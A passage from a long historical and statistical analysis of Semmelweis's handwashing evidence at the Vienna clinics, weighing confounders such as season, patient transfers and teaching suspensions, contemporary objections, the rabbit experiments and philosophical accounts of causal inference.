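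Semmelweis explained the low months by the change of assistant. Breit, who held the post that winter, seldom went to the morgue from December on, and the students followed his example. When Semmelweis came back in March, he dissected nearly every morning and then examined all the women in labour, and he concluded that he had caused the April deaths. Stang and colleagues liken this to what drug researchers call de-challenge and re-challenge. If a patient's symptoms stop when she comes off a drug and return when she takes it again, the evidence that the drug caused them is much stronger than if they had only stopped once.

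According to Sinclair, the hospital also cut the number of students that winter from 42 to 20, excluded almost all the foreigners and reduced examinations to a minimum. Towards the end of 1846, a commission had blamed the deaths on rough examinations by students, especially foreign ones. Mádai (1970), in *Semmelweis és a statisztikai tudomány* (Semmelweis and the science of statistics), counts the cut in students as one of several causes of the months of low mortality, along with Breit's return and the decline in dissection.

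The monthly figures cannot separate these causes. November, Breit's first full month, still had 32 deaths among 297 women. Deaths fell in December, when dissections had become rare and the commission had also acted. All the changes reduced the number of dirty hands that touched the patients, so the low winter death figures fit a broad form of the local-cause claim. They are poor evidence about corpses in particular, because fewer examinations would also have spread less infection between living patients.

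The episode is a good reason to distrust short runs of good months, and Semmelweis introduced hand washing straight after a terrible month, when some improvement was likely anyway. But the First Clinic's death rate then stayed below 5 per cent for twenty-one months in a row, from June 1847 to February 1849. Between January 1841 and May 1847, it had never stayed that low for more than four.

### Dying women moved to other wards

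When childbed fever was at its worst, the First Clinic transferred its sick patients in large groups to other wards of the General Hospital. If they died there, the General Hospital recorded the deaths, so the clinic's figures left them out. In May 1841, the clinic admitted 255 women and recorded only two deaths, but Semmelweis estimated that it had moved 60 to 80 patients elsewhere. The Second Clinic transferred only the occasional woman.

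Semmelweis stated that these transfers stopped in June 1847, except for patients with conditions such as syphilis or cowpox. If so, the earlier recorded death rates are too low and the later ones are about right, so the true fall was larger than the recorded one. The same bias makes the gap between the clinics before 1847 look smaller than it was.

It is unlikely that the washing only looked successful because the transfers quietly continued. Stang and colleagues calculated that to hide a death rate like that of 1846, the First Clinic would have had to send away another 360 dying women in 1848, eight times the 45 deaths it recorded. They regard this as unrealistic, and it is hard to see how a hospital could have kept it from Semmelweis's critics.

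### Women who avoided the First Clinic

Healthier women may have been better at avoiding the First Clinic, which would have left it with patients in worse health to begin with, as Semmelweis thought. Nobody recorded the women's health on admission, so Stang and colleagues could not correct for it. Lynøe and colleagues think the rota assigned women almost at random, so the two clinics' patients should have been similar in age, earlier births and complications of labour. Noakes and colleagues found no significant difference in mortality between the clinics for 1833 to 1840, before the decree separated the students.

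The figures for 1840 fit this less well. The decree came only in October, yet over the whole year 9.2 per cent of patients died in the First Clinic and 2.7 per cent in the Second. Either the male students had already gathered in the First Clinic, or its death rate was high that year for some other reason.

Avoidance could therefore explain part of the gap between the clinics, but not the fall in deaths within the First Clinic, unless the women admitted there from June 1847 were suddenly much healthier than those before them. Later patients may have been somewhat healthier as the clinic's reputation recovered, but that change would have been gradual and would have come only after the deaths had fallen.

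### Season

The washing began in late spring, when deaths usually fell, so some improvement was likely without it. For an average death rate of 10 or 11 per cent, the seasonal curve that Stang and colleagues fitted has a low of roughly 7 per cent. But the clinic's rate was 2.2 per cent in June 1847 and 1.2 per cent in July.

Season does not explain the fall in deaths, which also appears when winters are compared only with winters. In December, January and February from 1841 to early 1846, leaving out the lost month, 600 of 4,351 women died in the First Clinic, or 13.8 per cent. In the same months of the two winters with washing, 46 of 2,012 died, or 2.3 per cent.

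Semmelweis gave two reasons for the bad winters. More students attended then, because many were on vacation in summer. The assistant also taught operations on corpses just before the four o'clock round in winter, while in summer the heat made him postpone the class until the evening, after the round. This may well be right. But infections can also be seasonal for other reasons, and the returns do not record who had been dissecting on which day, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

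### Crowding

Semmelweis seems to have been wrong about crowding. He argued that it did no harm, but he had no record of how full the wards were, so he used the number of births in each month instead. Scholl reconstructs the ten tables Semmelweis devoted to this argument. January 1846 had the most births, 336, and 13.4 per cent of the mothers died. Twenty-four other months had fewer births but a higher death rate.

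Scholl points out that this argument is weaker than it looks, because increasing a cause beyond a certain level may do no further damage.

The transfers created a worse problem. The clinic sent sick patients away when many women were dying, so the recorded death rate was too low in the months that mattered most. When Stang and colleagues repeated the analysis for the First Clinic before the washing began, they found, as Semmelweis had, no sign that the risk of death rose with the number of patients. For each extra 50 women in a month, the risk was 0.95 times as high, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.17. They then looked at data that mass transfers had not distorted, from the First Clinic between June 1847 and December 1852 and from the Second between 1849 and 1852. In both clinics, the risk of death was higher in busier months.

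A modern reader would expect this of an infection that can pass between patients. It does not explain the fall in deaths in 1847, because the First Clinic became busier. Monthly returns show an average of about 250 women a month before November 1846 and about 295 during the handwashing. The mistake matters more for the universal claim, because Semmelweis had dismissed one of his opponents' favourite causes using figures that could not have revealed it.

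### The suspension of teaching

In March 1848 revolution reached Vienna and the hospital suspended clinical teaching. The First Clinic alone had 276 births that month, but Noakes and colleagues report that no mother died. They count this as further support for Semmelweis, since the students were away.

One month with no deaths is weak evidence when death rates are this low. The First Clinic had two deaths among 291 women in February, two among 305 in April and none among 261 in August.

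The suspension of teaching is a more serious objection. With no students there would have been fewer examinations, so the revolution as well as the chlorine might have contributed to the low death rate in 1848. The nine months from June 1847 to February 1848 are a cleaner test because they all came before the suspension. In that period 68 of 2,415 women died, or 2.8 per cent, which is a quarter of the old rate even with that autumn's outbreaks included. Most of the improvement therefore came while teaching continued, but the further drop to about 1 per cent in the spring of 1848 may have had more than one cause.

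### The newborns

Semmelweis believed that infants died of the same disease as their mothers, so handwashing should have protected them too. Stang and colleagues checked this using the yearly infant deaths recorded in a hospital report by Carl Haller.

From 1841 to 1846, 7.6 per cent of newborns died in the First Clinic and 3.8 per cent in the Second. In 1848 the rates were 4.2 and 3.2 per cent. The gap between the clinics shrank from 3.9 percentage points to 1.0, a difference-in-differences fall of 2.8 points (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.9). The effect was smaller than for mothers, as one would expect, since newborns die of many things that handwashing cannot prevent.

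The infants were born in the same clinics in the same years, so these figures share most of the weaknesses of the mothers' figures. The one advantage of the infant figures is that deaths in the Second Clinic hardly changed, so it matters much less how one allows for the background trend. If the First Clinic's rate had fallen by the same proportion as the Second's, it would have been about 6.4 per cent in 1848, but it was 4.2 per cent.

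### Which claims the figures support

The claim that the washing procedure reduced deaths holds up well under these tests. Each rival explanation accounts for at most part of the pattern, and the one clear bias in the recording of deaths made the washing look less effective than it was. How many deaths it prevented is much less certain. The risk ratio of 5.7 probably overstates the effect, since deaths also fell in the clinic that did not adopt the washing.

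The death figures give good support to the claim that the local cause involved the examiners' hands. The excess deaths in the First Clinic disappeared when the examiners disinfected their hands, and it is hard to think of another route that chlorine on the hands would have blocked. The evidence that the hands carried matter from corpses is less direct. Scholl illustrates the problem with a deliberately far-fetched example in which chlorinated lime cures childbed fever and the examiners give their patients small doses of it with their fingers. The death figures would be the same. A less fanciful alternative is that much of what the chlorine destroyed came from other patients.

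Semmelweis could have tested the local-cause claim more directly within the First Clinic. Often more than a hundred women a month came to the two clinics after giving birth in the street. Students had little interest in examining them, because the birth was over. By tabulating deaths among these women and among those who gave birth inside, he could have compared unexamined with examined patients in the same wards and the same weeks. Semmelweis was sure that the women who gave birth in the street did better, but he never drew up the table and later wrote that he had felt no need to.

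The longer history adds some evidence about corpses. Noakes and colleagues used the Dublin maternity hospital for comparison, where doctors did not go from autopsies to the labour wards. From 1784 to 1822 mortality in Vienna and Dublin was about the same. After 1823, when dissection became part of the training in Vienna, it rose there and stayed flat in Dublin. Two hospitals in different countries differ in many ways, but the timing favours Semmelweis. (Jadraque and Carter criticise Noakes and colleagues severely over the years after March 1849, which do not affect this comparison.)

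Dublin's figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that dissection explains everything. From 1841 to 1846 Dublin lost about 1.1 per cent of its patients, while Vienna's Second Clinic, whose pupils did no autopsies, lost 3.9 per cent. Noakes and colleagues infer that one factor was at work only in the First Clinic and that others affected both clinics. Semmelweis could reply that decaying matter also reached the Second Clinic on sponges, linen or the hands of its staff. That may be so, but the returns contain nothing about sponges or linen. They also can't explain why the Second Clinic's rate fell from 2.8 per cent in 1846 to 1.0 per cent in 1847 without any chlorine. The universal claim required Semmelweis to trace such changes to decaying matter, which he could not do from the death figures.

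## The objection that the fall in deaths proved nothing

Semmelweis published the full monthly figures only years later. Physicians who had to judge the washing between 1847 and 1850 had far less data, and some of it was wrong. The hospital was partly to blame. Charles Routh, an English doctor who had trained in the First Clinic, described its death rates to a medical audience in November 1848 but warned that his numbers were approximate because the hospital kept its statistics secret. His lecture is in *Semmelweis' gesammelte Werke* (1905), the collected edition of Semmelweis's writings, with the other early announcements.

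### Hebra's comparison

Hebra announced the discovery in a Vienna medical journal in December 1847. He described the suspicion about corpses, gave the recipe for the chlorine solution and offered one comparison. In April and May, before the washing began, more than 18 of every 100 women had died. From then until 26 November there were 47 deaths among 1,547 births, which he printed as 2.45 per cent.

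Both percentages are wrong. Forty-seven deaths among 1,547 births is 3.04 per cent. In the monthly returns, 93 of 606 women, or 15.3 per cent, died in April and May, and the rate reached 18 per cent only in April. Both errors make the washing look more effective than it was, though a fall from 15 per cent to 3 would still have been striking.

Hebra's choice of months matters more. Kadar and Croft point out that he took April and May to represent the time before the washing and left out the three months before them. From January to March 1847, with no chlorine in use, 27 of 928 women died, or 2.9 per cent. So the death rate in Hebra's washing period was no lower than in a quarter that had ended only two months before the washing began. Klein must have known this because he ran the clinic, though a reader in another city could not have.

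Kadar and Croft also complain that Hebra's average obscured the outbreaks of that autumn. Hebra did describe them, listing the careless students in September, the cancer patient in October and the woman with the discharging leg, and he took all three as further support for the theory. But he gave no monthly numbers, so nobody could see how large the setbacks were. He also gave no figures for the Second Clinic. He ended by asking the heads of all maternity hospitals to confirm or refute the result.

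In April 1848 Hebra published a second notice, which compared the discovery to Edward Jenner's vaccination against smallpox. According to Kadar and Croft, the notice contained no additional data, but a footnote in Semmelweis's collected works brings the count up to 67 deaths among 2,670 women in ten months, with none in March. Hebra added that the clinic had often lost more than 67 women in a single month. According to the monthly returns from 1841 on, this had happened only twice, in October and December 1842.

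A fairer comparison within 1847 sets all five months before the washing against the seven after it, but what looks like a misprint in Semmelweis's book distorts the result. Its table gives 912 births for February 1847, with 6 deaths and a rate of 1.98 per cent, which fits about 300 births. Lynøe and colleagues calculate that the death rate from January to May is 5.6 per cent if February had 912 births and 7.8 per cent if it had 312, against 3.0 per cent from June to December. The twelve months add up to the 3,375 births published in 1849 only if February had 312, which confirms the lower number.

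Lynøe and colleagues think the mistaken 5.6 per cent strengthened Klein's doubts, but this is unlikely because the misprint is in a book published more than ten years later. The misprint is more likely to mislead modern readers.

### Wieger's table and the answer from Paris

Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had seen the hand-washing begin, published the first yearly figures in April 1849. Kadar and Croft translated his article and the Paris editorial that answered it as *Prophylactic measures employed at the Vienna General Hospital* (Gazette médicale de Paris, translated 2020). Wieger had waited, hoping that someone with more authority would write. The only French notice he had seen, in *L'Union Médicale*, appeared under the heading "Dubious Anecdotes".

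In Wieger's table, the First Clinic lost between 7 and 17 per cent of its patients in every year from 1840 to 1846, then 5.2 per cent in 1847 and 1.3 per cent in 1848. This was much better evidence than Hebra's, because no one could say that he had picked two bad months.

But he had no monthly figures, so he estimated the deaths after the washing began by assuming that the first five months of 1847 had been as deadly as the average of the previous seven years. That left 26 deaths for the other seven months, which he thought was close to the truth. The real number was 56. His estimate was too low because the winter had been mild. He did not know this, so his readers did not learn of the best evidence for doubting him.

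Wieger also wrote that in one year the First Clinic had lost 600 women and the Second only 32. No year in the returns matches these figures. In 1842, the First Clinic's worst year, it lost 518 women and the Second lost 202. The Second Clinic did lose 32 women in 1847, but the First lost 176 that year.

The editor of the *Gazette médicale de Paris* replied in 1850 that the doctrine did not follow from the facts, though he did not call it false. He argued that the fall in deaths "could derive from some completely separate circumstance", and that everyone knew how unpredictably epidemics of childbed fever came and went.

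Wieger had mocked the idea that the *genius epidemicus*, an old name for epidemic influence, left Vienna exactly when the washing started. The editor answered that it had never left, since the clinic still lost 176 women in 1847 and 45 in 1848. This is a bad argument, because 120 of the 176 women had died by the time the washing began near the end of May. The editor lacked the monthly figures too, but he could see that the 1847 total included five months without chlorine.

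He then argued that the epidemic influence had gone away at other times, citing the Second Clinic's 32 deaths. But by Wieger's account, 600 women died next door in the same year, and an influence on the whole district could not explain that difference.

The editor's remaining point was better. Midwives also handled some corpses, he wrote, so how could a mere difference in the number of autopsies produce such an enormous difference in deaths? Wieger had exaggerated the gap in deaths, which made the explanation he supported harder to believe. The editor would not accept that matter from corpses started the outbreaks, but he willingly granted that putrid discharge from a sick woman could sometimes infect another, which was already a reason to disinfect one's hands between patients.

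### Klein's version

Klein seems to have reasoned the same way. Kadar and Croft rely here on documents that the historian Erna Lesky found in the Austrian archives and published in 1964, but they do not quote Klein. Lynøe and colleagues only paraphrase him as attributing the difference to natural variation, so the outline of his view is clearer than its details.

Semmelweis's supporters knew about the problem early. Hermann Schwartz, a young doctor visiting from Kiel, wrote home that one did not yet dare to say *propter hoc* (because of it) with certainty, but could at least say *post hoc* (after it). Kadar and Croft date the letter to December 1849, but it must be from December 1847, because Gustav Michaelis, the director of the Kiel maternity hospital, answered it in March 1848.

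Kadar and Croft conclude that this was probably the dominant objection, at least in Europe. One editorial, one professor's opinion and a similar complaint from Copenhagen are weak evidence of opinion across Europe. However, the professor headed the clinic, so his opinion mattered more than most.

### The argument in steps

The post hoc objection runs as follows:

1. Deaths in the First Clinic fell after the washing began.
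2. Deaths from childbed fever often rise and fall sharply when nobody has changed anything.
3. A fall as large and as long as this one could therefore have happened without the washing.
4. So the fall does not show that the washing caused it.

Nobody disputed that deaths had fallen or that they fluctuated. The objection was that they could have fallen without the washing. If "could" means only that such a fall is conceivable, the same argument would defeat the evidence for any treatment, including Jenner's vaccination. The objection has force only if such a fall was reasonably likely without the washing, which depends on how far the death rate normally moved and how long it stayed low.

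The conclusion is also modest, since it gives no reason to think that the washing fails. Chlorinated lime was cheap, so a doctor who was unsure could go on using it while he found out whether it worked.

### Seven good months and twenty-one

The death rate varied enormously from month to month. Lynøe and colleagues give a range of 0.74 to 22.55 per cent within 1841 alone. In July 1843 the First Clinic lost one woman of 191, and three months later it lost 44 of 250. One good month after a reform therefore could not show that the reform had worked.

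Another reform at the clinic had also recently seemed to work. Deaths fell after the cut in student numbers, then soared in April 1847. Skoda cited this relapse in his October 1849 lecture to show that the commission had been wrong to blame rough handling. The relapse was also a good reason not to trust another few months of low mortality, and in December 1847 Semmelweis had only six.

By the end of 1847, Semmelweis had seven months of results with chlorine washing, and the death rate over that period was 3.0 per cent. From March to September 1841, without chlorine, the clinic had recorded 51 deaths among 1,612 births, or 3.2 per cent. Transfers to other wards lowered the recorded deaths in 1841, but anyone judging by those records would have found a precedent for the 1847 rate.

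The low death rates of 1841 ended in September, however, while those of 1847 continued into the season when deaths usually rose. From October to December 1847 the First Clinic lost 3.8 per cent of its patients, and it had never lost less than 8 per cent in the same months of the previous five years. Someone with the monthly returns could have noticed this by New Year. It was a reason to take the washing seriously, though one autumn was still a small sample.

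Over the twenty-one months from June 1847 to February 1849, the First Clinic's death rate was 2.0 per cent. The lowest rate over any twenty-one consecutive months between January 1841 and May 1847 was 7.2 per cent, more than three times as high. A critic who attributed the new figures to ordinary fluctuation had to suppose a fluctuation unlike any in the clinic's recent records. Something else could still have changed in 1847 and stayed changed, and figures from the First Clinic alone could not rule that out, however many months they covered.

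### The clinic next door

Comparing the First Clinic with the Second could help test this objection, and the Second's figures were public by the end of 1849. Haller's hospital report for 1848 compared ten years of deaths in the two clinics, and Skoda presented much of the same table to the Academy of Sciences. The First Clinic had the higher death rate in every year from 1839 to 1846, but the gap had disappeared in 1848. In 1849, up to the beginning of September, 60 women died in the First Clinic and 76 in the Second.

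A critic could have pointed out that deaths also fell in the Second Clinic in 1847, without any chlorine. But a mild year in both clinics does not explain why a gap between them that had lasted eight years disappeared. To explain that, the critic needed an influence that had raised deaths more in the First Clinic than in the Second year after year, and then stopped doing so at about the time the washing began.

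Wieger also replied that the hospital had tried exchanging the wards of the two clinics before Semmelweis's time, and "Death followed the first clinic into the ward of the second!" If so, the cause lay in the people or their routine, not the rooms. Wieger gave no date or numbers, and Kadar and Croft regard his report as entirely new information, so it rests on his word alone. But the Paris editor did not dispute the story. He repeated it in his summary, then returned to epidemic influence as the explanation without saying why that influence would follow the medical students from one ward to the other.

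Wieger's account of the supervision is less convincing. For each woman in labour, the staff recorded the names of the student and the midwife who attended her. When deaths rose slightly, they used the list to find students who had washed carelessly, and expelled some of them. Wieger reported that the epidemic then died out for good. But the staff looked for careless students only after deaths had risen, and such a search will usually find some, whether or not they caused the deaths. Wieger could have used the list to compare deaths among the patients of careful and careless students, but he gave no such count.

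### Attempts to settle it

Results from other hospitals would also have helped answer the objection. According to Skoda, Michaelis was about to close his hospital in Kiel again when he heard of the discovery, and he had only one more case after he introduced the washing. *Felette fontos tapasztalatok a szülőházakban járványos gyermekágyi láz kóroktanáról*, a Hungarian translation of Hebra's notices and the correspondence that followed, includes Michaelis's own letter. He wrote that health in the hospital had begun to improve while he was thinking of closing it, but he did not make clear whether this was before or after the washing started. He had only about thirty births to go on, and he thought it would be improper to set them beside the large body of evidence from Vienna. His result was encouraging but open to the same objection.

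Skoda also proposed a more thorough inquiry. It would have compared a monthly table of births and deaths with a list of the assistants and students, showing which of them had been dissecting. If deaths had risen and fallen with the dissecting over twenty years, chance would have been a poor explanation. He also wanted a count of deaths among women who had given birth in the street, and figures from other maternity hospitals. The medical faculty agreed by a large majority, but the ministry stopped the inquiry after Klein protested. Semmelweis turned to experiments on rabbits instead.

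One critic, a Dr Zipfel, attempted a test of this kind. In May 1850 Semmelweis told Vienna's society of physicians that deaths in the Second Clinic had also risen whenever its assistant dissected a great deal. Zipfel, who had been the assistant in 1842 and 1843, went back to the records and found 41 autopsies under his own name in 1842. He sorted the women who had given birth around those days by the hour of delivery. Only 5 per cent had died among those who gave birth soon after an autopsy, when his hands should have been most dangerous if Semmelweis was right, compared with 10 to 12 per cent among those who gave birth shortly before one or a full day or more after it.

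Zipfel, whose reply is in Semmelweis's collected works, thought this was pure chance. He remarked that everyone would have counted the opposite result as confirmation. Semmelweis answered that most autopsies had never gone into the records, so Zipfel had sorted the women by the wrong times. That may well be true, but then the same records could not have supported Semmelweis either.

Zipfel added that 5 of the 147 women who had given birth in the street that year had died, and he counted this against Semmelweis too. Semmelweis accepted that the number was bad and tried to explain it away. Neither seems to have compared it with the rest of the clinic. Five of 147 is 3.4 per cent, whereas the Second Clinic as a whole lost 7.6 per cent in 1842. The figure supported Semmelweis, although five deaths are too few to prove much.

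### When the objection stopped being reasonable

In December 1847 a careful physician could reasonably have withheld judgement. Hebra had reported six months of results, against a baseline that made the fall in deaths look larger, and had given no figures from the Second Clinic. A physician who knew about the mild winter had even more reason for caution. The right response was to try the handwashing and count the deaths, as Hebra asked.

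By the end of 1849 the objection was no longer a good reason to doubt that the washing saved lives. The death rate had stayed low for more than two years, and the gap between the clinics had closed. The Paris editor may not have seen the figures for both clinics, so his doubt is easier to excuse than his arguments. Klein is harder to excuse, because he had his own clinic's records and could have checked whether its death rate had ever stayed so low for two years before.

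The objection kept more of its force against the claim about corpses, which no run of good months could settle, however long.

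## Whether the missing germ theory explains the resistance

Semmelweis worked before anyone had shown that bacteria cause disease, and many modern writers think this explains the resistance he met. Science-Based Medicine (2025), a medical blog, makes this argument in response to people who compare themselves to him. His study came nearly two decades before Louis Pasteur's work on germs, so there was "no theoretical mechanistic framework" to explain why chlorine protected women when soap did not.

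Semmelweis did have an explanation for that particular fact, since soap left the smell of the dissecting room on the students' hands and chlorine removed it. He also had an account of how the matter on their hands did its harm. With the details that Kadar and Croft give, his mechanism had five steps:

1. Decaying matter sticks to the examiner's hand, in amounts too small to see but large enough to smell.
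2. The hand carries it into the birth canal.
3. It enters the blood through the place where the placenta was attached, or through injuries from the birth.
4. The blood itself begins to decompose.
5. The damage found at autopsy follows.

Semmelweis could smell the matter in the first step. Kolletschka's death suggested that matter from a corpse could enter the blood and cause the same damage as childbed fever. Semmelweis inferred the third and fourth steps.

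Semmelweis blamed childbed fever on decaying matter that a hand could carry and chlorine could destroy, but in his account this matter was not alive and did not multiply. The idea of living agents was already available. The Dutch lens grinder Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had described microorganisms in 1676, though physicians took them for a product of disease rather than its cause. In 1840 the anatomist Jakob Henle conjectured that microscopic parasites caused infectious diseases, and Braun took up the conjecture in his long 1855 account of childbed fever. Semmelweis dismissed the whole account, including that part, as a "chaos" not worth explaining. According to Carter, he showed no interest in whether microorganisms might cause the fever.

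### A trace under a fingernail

Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, found the weak point in Semmelweis's argument in 1848, when he commented on the first results from Vienna. According to Lynøe and colleagues, he argued mainly that the small amount of matter under a physician's nails could not be enough to kill a patient, and that the fall in deaths was a statistical fluctuation. He found Semmelweis's views "too unclear, his observations too volatile, and his experience too uncertain" to support a scientific conclusion.

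Lynøe and colleagues call Levy's criticism a typical response to Hebra's first notice. Kadar and Croft know of no response to that notice, so Levy's view may not have been common. But his first argument was a good one against the theory as it stood. The effect of an ordinary poison depends on the dose, and Semmelweis was proposing that an invisible smear could kill a grown woman within days, even after her blood had diluted it.

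A living agent could explain how a small amount of material on a finger did great harm, because it multiplies. A bacterium that divided once an hour would have about a billion descendants after thirty hours, so the starting amount would hardly matter. Semmelweis had no equivalent explanation. He could have said that decay spreads through the blood as rot spreads through fruit, which would also account for the harm, but he had no experiment to show it.

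Semmelweis could point to the case of Kolletschka, a healthy man apparently killed by a trace of matter on a knife. Physicians also knew that a trace of matter from a smallpox sore could give someone smallpox. This was the best precedent for the idea that a trace could kill, but Semmelweis could not make much use of it because he denied that childbed fever was contagious in the way smallpox was.

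Semmelweis also had some evidence that the dose mattered. According to Stang and colleagues, he estimated that a woman whose first stage of labour lasted three days in the First Clinic went through at least thirty examinations, and nearly all women with such labours fell ill. More examinations would have meant both more decaying matter and more chances of picking up a living germ, so the pattern fits either kind of agent. Levy could not have learned from it how small a dose was enough to cause illness.

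Levy's two arguments supported each other. If deaths fell because chlorine removed a trace of something, then a trace could kill, however unlikely that had seemed. Levy could keep his first argument only by doubting the figures, and his second argument gave him a reason to doubt them.

A missing mechanism can justify being slow to accept the washing, but enough evidence that it works should overcome the doubt, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that early in 1848 a physician thought the odds were 20 to 1 against the washing, because he could not see how a trace could kill. Suppose he also judged Hebra's figures ten times as likely if the washing worked as if it did not. He should then have put the odds at 2 to 1 against, while a colleague who started with even odds and judged the figures the same way should have reached 10 to 1 in favour. If the doubter then saw the figures for both clinics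 in 1848, and judged those twenty times as likely if the washing worked, he too should have reached 10 to 1 in favour.

Many critics preferred epidemic influence as an explanation, but it had no better mechanism. Semmelweis called the changes behind it "as yet not precisely defined" and complained that it explained the unknown by the unknown. Anyone who rejected his theory because a step was missing should have rejected epidemic influence too.

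### The rabbits

Skoda suggested that Semmelweis experiment on animals. According to Sinclair, he did so after Semmelweis had refused to present his doctrine to the medical society. Semmelweis worked with Georg Lautner, assistant to the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky. Lautner's arrest after the riots of October 1848 delayed the start of the experiments.

In the spring and summer of 1849 they put discharge from an inflamed womb, pus from abscesses and similar infected fluids into the genital tracts of nine rabbits that had recently given birth. Lynøe and colleagues report that seven of the nine showed damage like that in women who had died of childbed fever. Scholl writes as if all nine did, but Stang and colleagues confirm that some rabbits did not develop pyaemia, a blood poisoning that spreads inflammation and abscesses through the body.

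Semmelweis's experiments on rabbits were careless compared with his work in the clinic. Scholl points out that he changed his method, used different fluids without any system and, as far as anyone knows, had no control animals. Without controls, he could not tell whether decaying matter had harmed the rabbits or whether any foreign fluid would have done so. Friedrich Scanzoni, one of his opponents, thought it trivial that such crude treatment should cause pyaemia in an animal.

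The rabbits also received large amounts of matter, so the experiments could not answer Levy's objection. A better test would have used smaller and smaller doses, or infected each rabbit with matter from the one before. If the last rabbit had fallen as ill as the first, it would have been hard to argue that a fixed quantity of poison was responsible.

Another critic, Bernard Seyfert, doubted that the matter could enter the blood of an otherwise healthy woman. Semmelweis had tried to deal with this in his experiments on rabbits. He first applied the fluids with a brush, then changed to a syringe in case the bristles were causing wounds. But he treated the rabbits after they had given birth, whereas he thought that examiners usually infected women during labour. He considered the first stage, before the placenta had come away and left a wound, the most dangerous, so the rabbits were not a close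 match.

Wieger, who was fully convinced by Semmelweis's theory, tried similar experiments on pregnant and newly delivered rabbits and could not infect any of them. He gave no details, so what he did differently is unknown. His failure is still evidence that the effect was not easy to reproduce.

Professor Ernst Brücke carried out a second series in the spring and summer of 1850. The results were ambiguous, and he advised that only a continued clinical trial could confirm or refute the hypothesis. By then Semmelweis had lost his post in the clinic and could not run one.

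Semmelweis cited a demanding standard for such experiments, from the physician Josef Hamernik. Stang and colleagues list its three conditions. The supposed cause must always have the same effect, an experimenter must be able to produce the effect with it, and whenever the experiment fails, someone must find out why. Semmelweis met the second condition. He avoided the first by arguing that decaying matter was necessary but not sufficient for the disease. He failed the third because he could not say why some rabbits had stayed free of pyaemia. He then added his own condition, that removing the cause should reduce the disease, which the washing had already met.

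Sinclair thought that the experiments "never led to anything". When a scientific society later voted money for more of them, Semmelweis refused to resume because he considered the clinical evidence sufficient, and Sinclair agreed. They were right that it was sufficient to show that the procedure worked, since experiments on rabbits could add little to two years of low mortality. But the success of washing had not established whether matter from corpses was responsible, and good animal experiments would have helped answer that question.

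### What the experiments were for

Scholl thinks Semmelweis was looking for a mechanism. The clinical results showed that washing worked but not what it removed, and the rabbit experiments were meant to show this. Semmelweis wrote that he experimented to test his views directly, and his change from brush to syringe makes sense only if he cared how the matter got in. Kadar and Croft reply that he was answering the post hoc objection, which Klein had already raised. On their reading, he wanted to prove that decaying matter could be sufficient to cause the disease if it was putrid enough and could enter the blood.

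Both readings have evidence behind them, and they conflict less than Kadar and Croft suggest. The rabbit experiments could not show that deaths in the First Clinic fell because of chlorine rather than because an epidemic had passed. They could answer Klein only indirectly, by showing that the matter on the students' hands could cause the disease. That would have made coincidence a less plausible explanation, and it would also have tested part of the mechanism.

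Skoda also seems to have understood that evidence about how a cause works can strengthen the evidence that it works. In his lecture of October 1849 he listed further statistics that could test the discovery, then remarked that the other tasks would matter less if the experiments on rabbits succeeded. So he treated statistics and experiments as two routes to the same conclusion, though he was too hopeful about the experiments.

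### Whether figures need a mechanism

Philosophers disagree about whether figures alone can establish a cause. The same question arises in the dispute over AI risk, when people demand a mechanism. In a 1966 textbook, Hempel used Semmelweis to illustrate the hypothetico-deductive method, in which a scientist derives a prediction from a hypothesis and checks it. If the atmosphere had caused the extra deaths, both clinics should have suffered equally, but one had a higher death rate. The rate fell when corpse matter was destroyed, as it should have if that matter was the cause.

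The method is better at rejecting hypotheses than at confirming them, because several hypotheses can make the same correct prediction. Even the rejections were less decisive than Hempel made them look. Scholl cites Eduard Lumpe, a former physician at the hospital, who suggested in 1845 that a general epidemic influence combined with a local miasma. Lumpe took the difference between the clinics as evidence of how powerful the local miasma was.

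Peter Lipton argued that Semmelweis's reasoning was an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the facts if it were true. Comparing deaths before and after the washing began shows at most that washing made a difference. To conclude that corpse matter made the difference, Semmelweis also had to judge that such matter, if present, would explain the deaths well. Lipton describes this step correctly, but a good explanation can still be false, and Semmelweis's was wrong about what in the matter caused the deaths.

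Neither Hempel nor Lipton mentions the rabbits, which Scholl considers a serious omission.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim in medicine needs both statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism. In a 2007 paper that Scholl discusses, they argue that only germ theory could have supplied the mechanism for Semmelweis's claim. If so, physicians had a principled reason to withhold judgement for decades. Scholl finds this too pessimistic, since what counts as a complete mechanism changes over time. A modern account would include the molecules on the surface of cells. In 1850 it might have been enough to establish firmly that corpse matter in the blood produces pyaemia.

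Scholl is right about what physicians could have accepted, though Semmelweis had not established it firmly. Requiring both kinds of evidence is reasonable for Semmelweis's local-cause claim, which is partly about mechanism, but too strict for his procedure claim. Edward Jenner's vaccination spread across Europe although nobody knew how cowpox protected people from smallpox, and a physician who waited for an explanation before vaccinating would have let patients die.

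### Whether a paradigm stood in the way

In 2005, Donald Gillies explained the resistance with Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, the shared theory within which scientists do their ordinary work. When a result conflicts with the paradigm, they usually blame the result or the person who obtained it. On this reading, Levy and Klein appealed to chance because their theories could not accommodate what Semmelweis had found. Gillies added that medical paradigms are especially hard to change because hospitals, authorities and reputations depend on them.

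Zuzana Parusniková objected in 2023 that a Kuhnian account risks treating dogmatism as normal. She preferred Karl Popper's picture of science, in which researchers propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them. She attributed the resistance mainly to Semmelweis's insistence on a single cause. In a 2025 reply, Lynøe and colleagues grant that Popper describes fairly well how Semmelweis discarded one hypothesis after another, but they think Kuhn describes his opponents better. They put more weight on premature publication and on the physicians' reluctance to accept responsibility for the deaths.

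Parusniková's explanation can account for later hostility to Semmelweis, but not for how the resistance began. He seems to have first made the universal claim in May 1850, after Levy had written and Klein had rejected the results.

The Kuhnian reading has a different problem, which is that physicians did not share one theory of childbed fever that Semmelweis could have threatened. They combined miasma, epidemic influence and contagion as they saw fit, and Braun listed thirty causes. They did share the habit of defining diseases by symptoms and by damage to the body, which helps explain why they found a single necessary cause so strange. It explains much less about their doubts over the washing. Physicians could reasonably object that Hebra's figures came from an experiment without controls, whatever theory of disease they held.

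### Whether he should have left the theory out

Lynøe and colleagues suggest that Semmelweis might have succeeded with a "black box" approach, reporting only the input (chlorine washing) and the output (fewer deaths) without saying why it worked. Writing for Uppsala University in *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?*, Klingvall (2025) likewise concludes that new discoveries may meet less resistance when researchers present neutral trial results without an unproven hypothesis.

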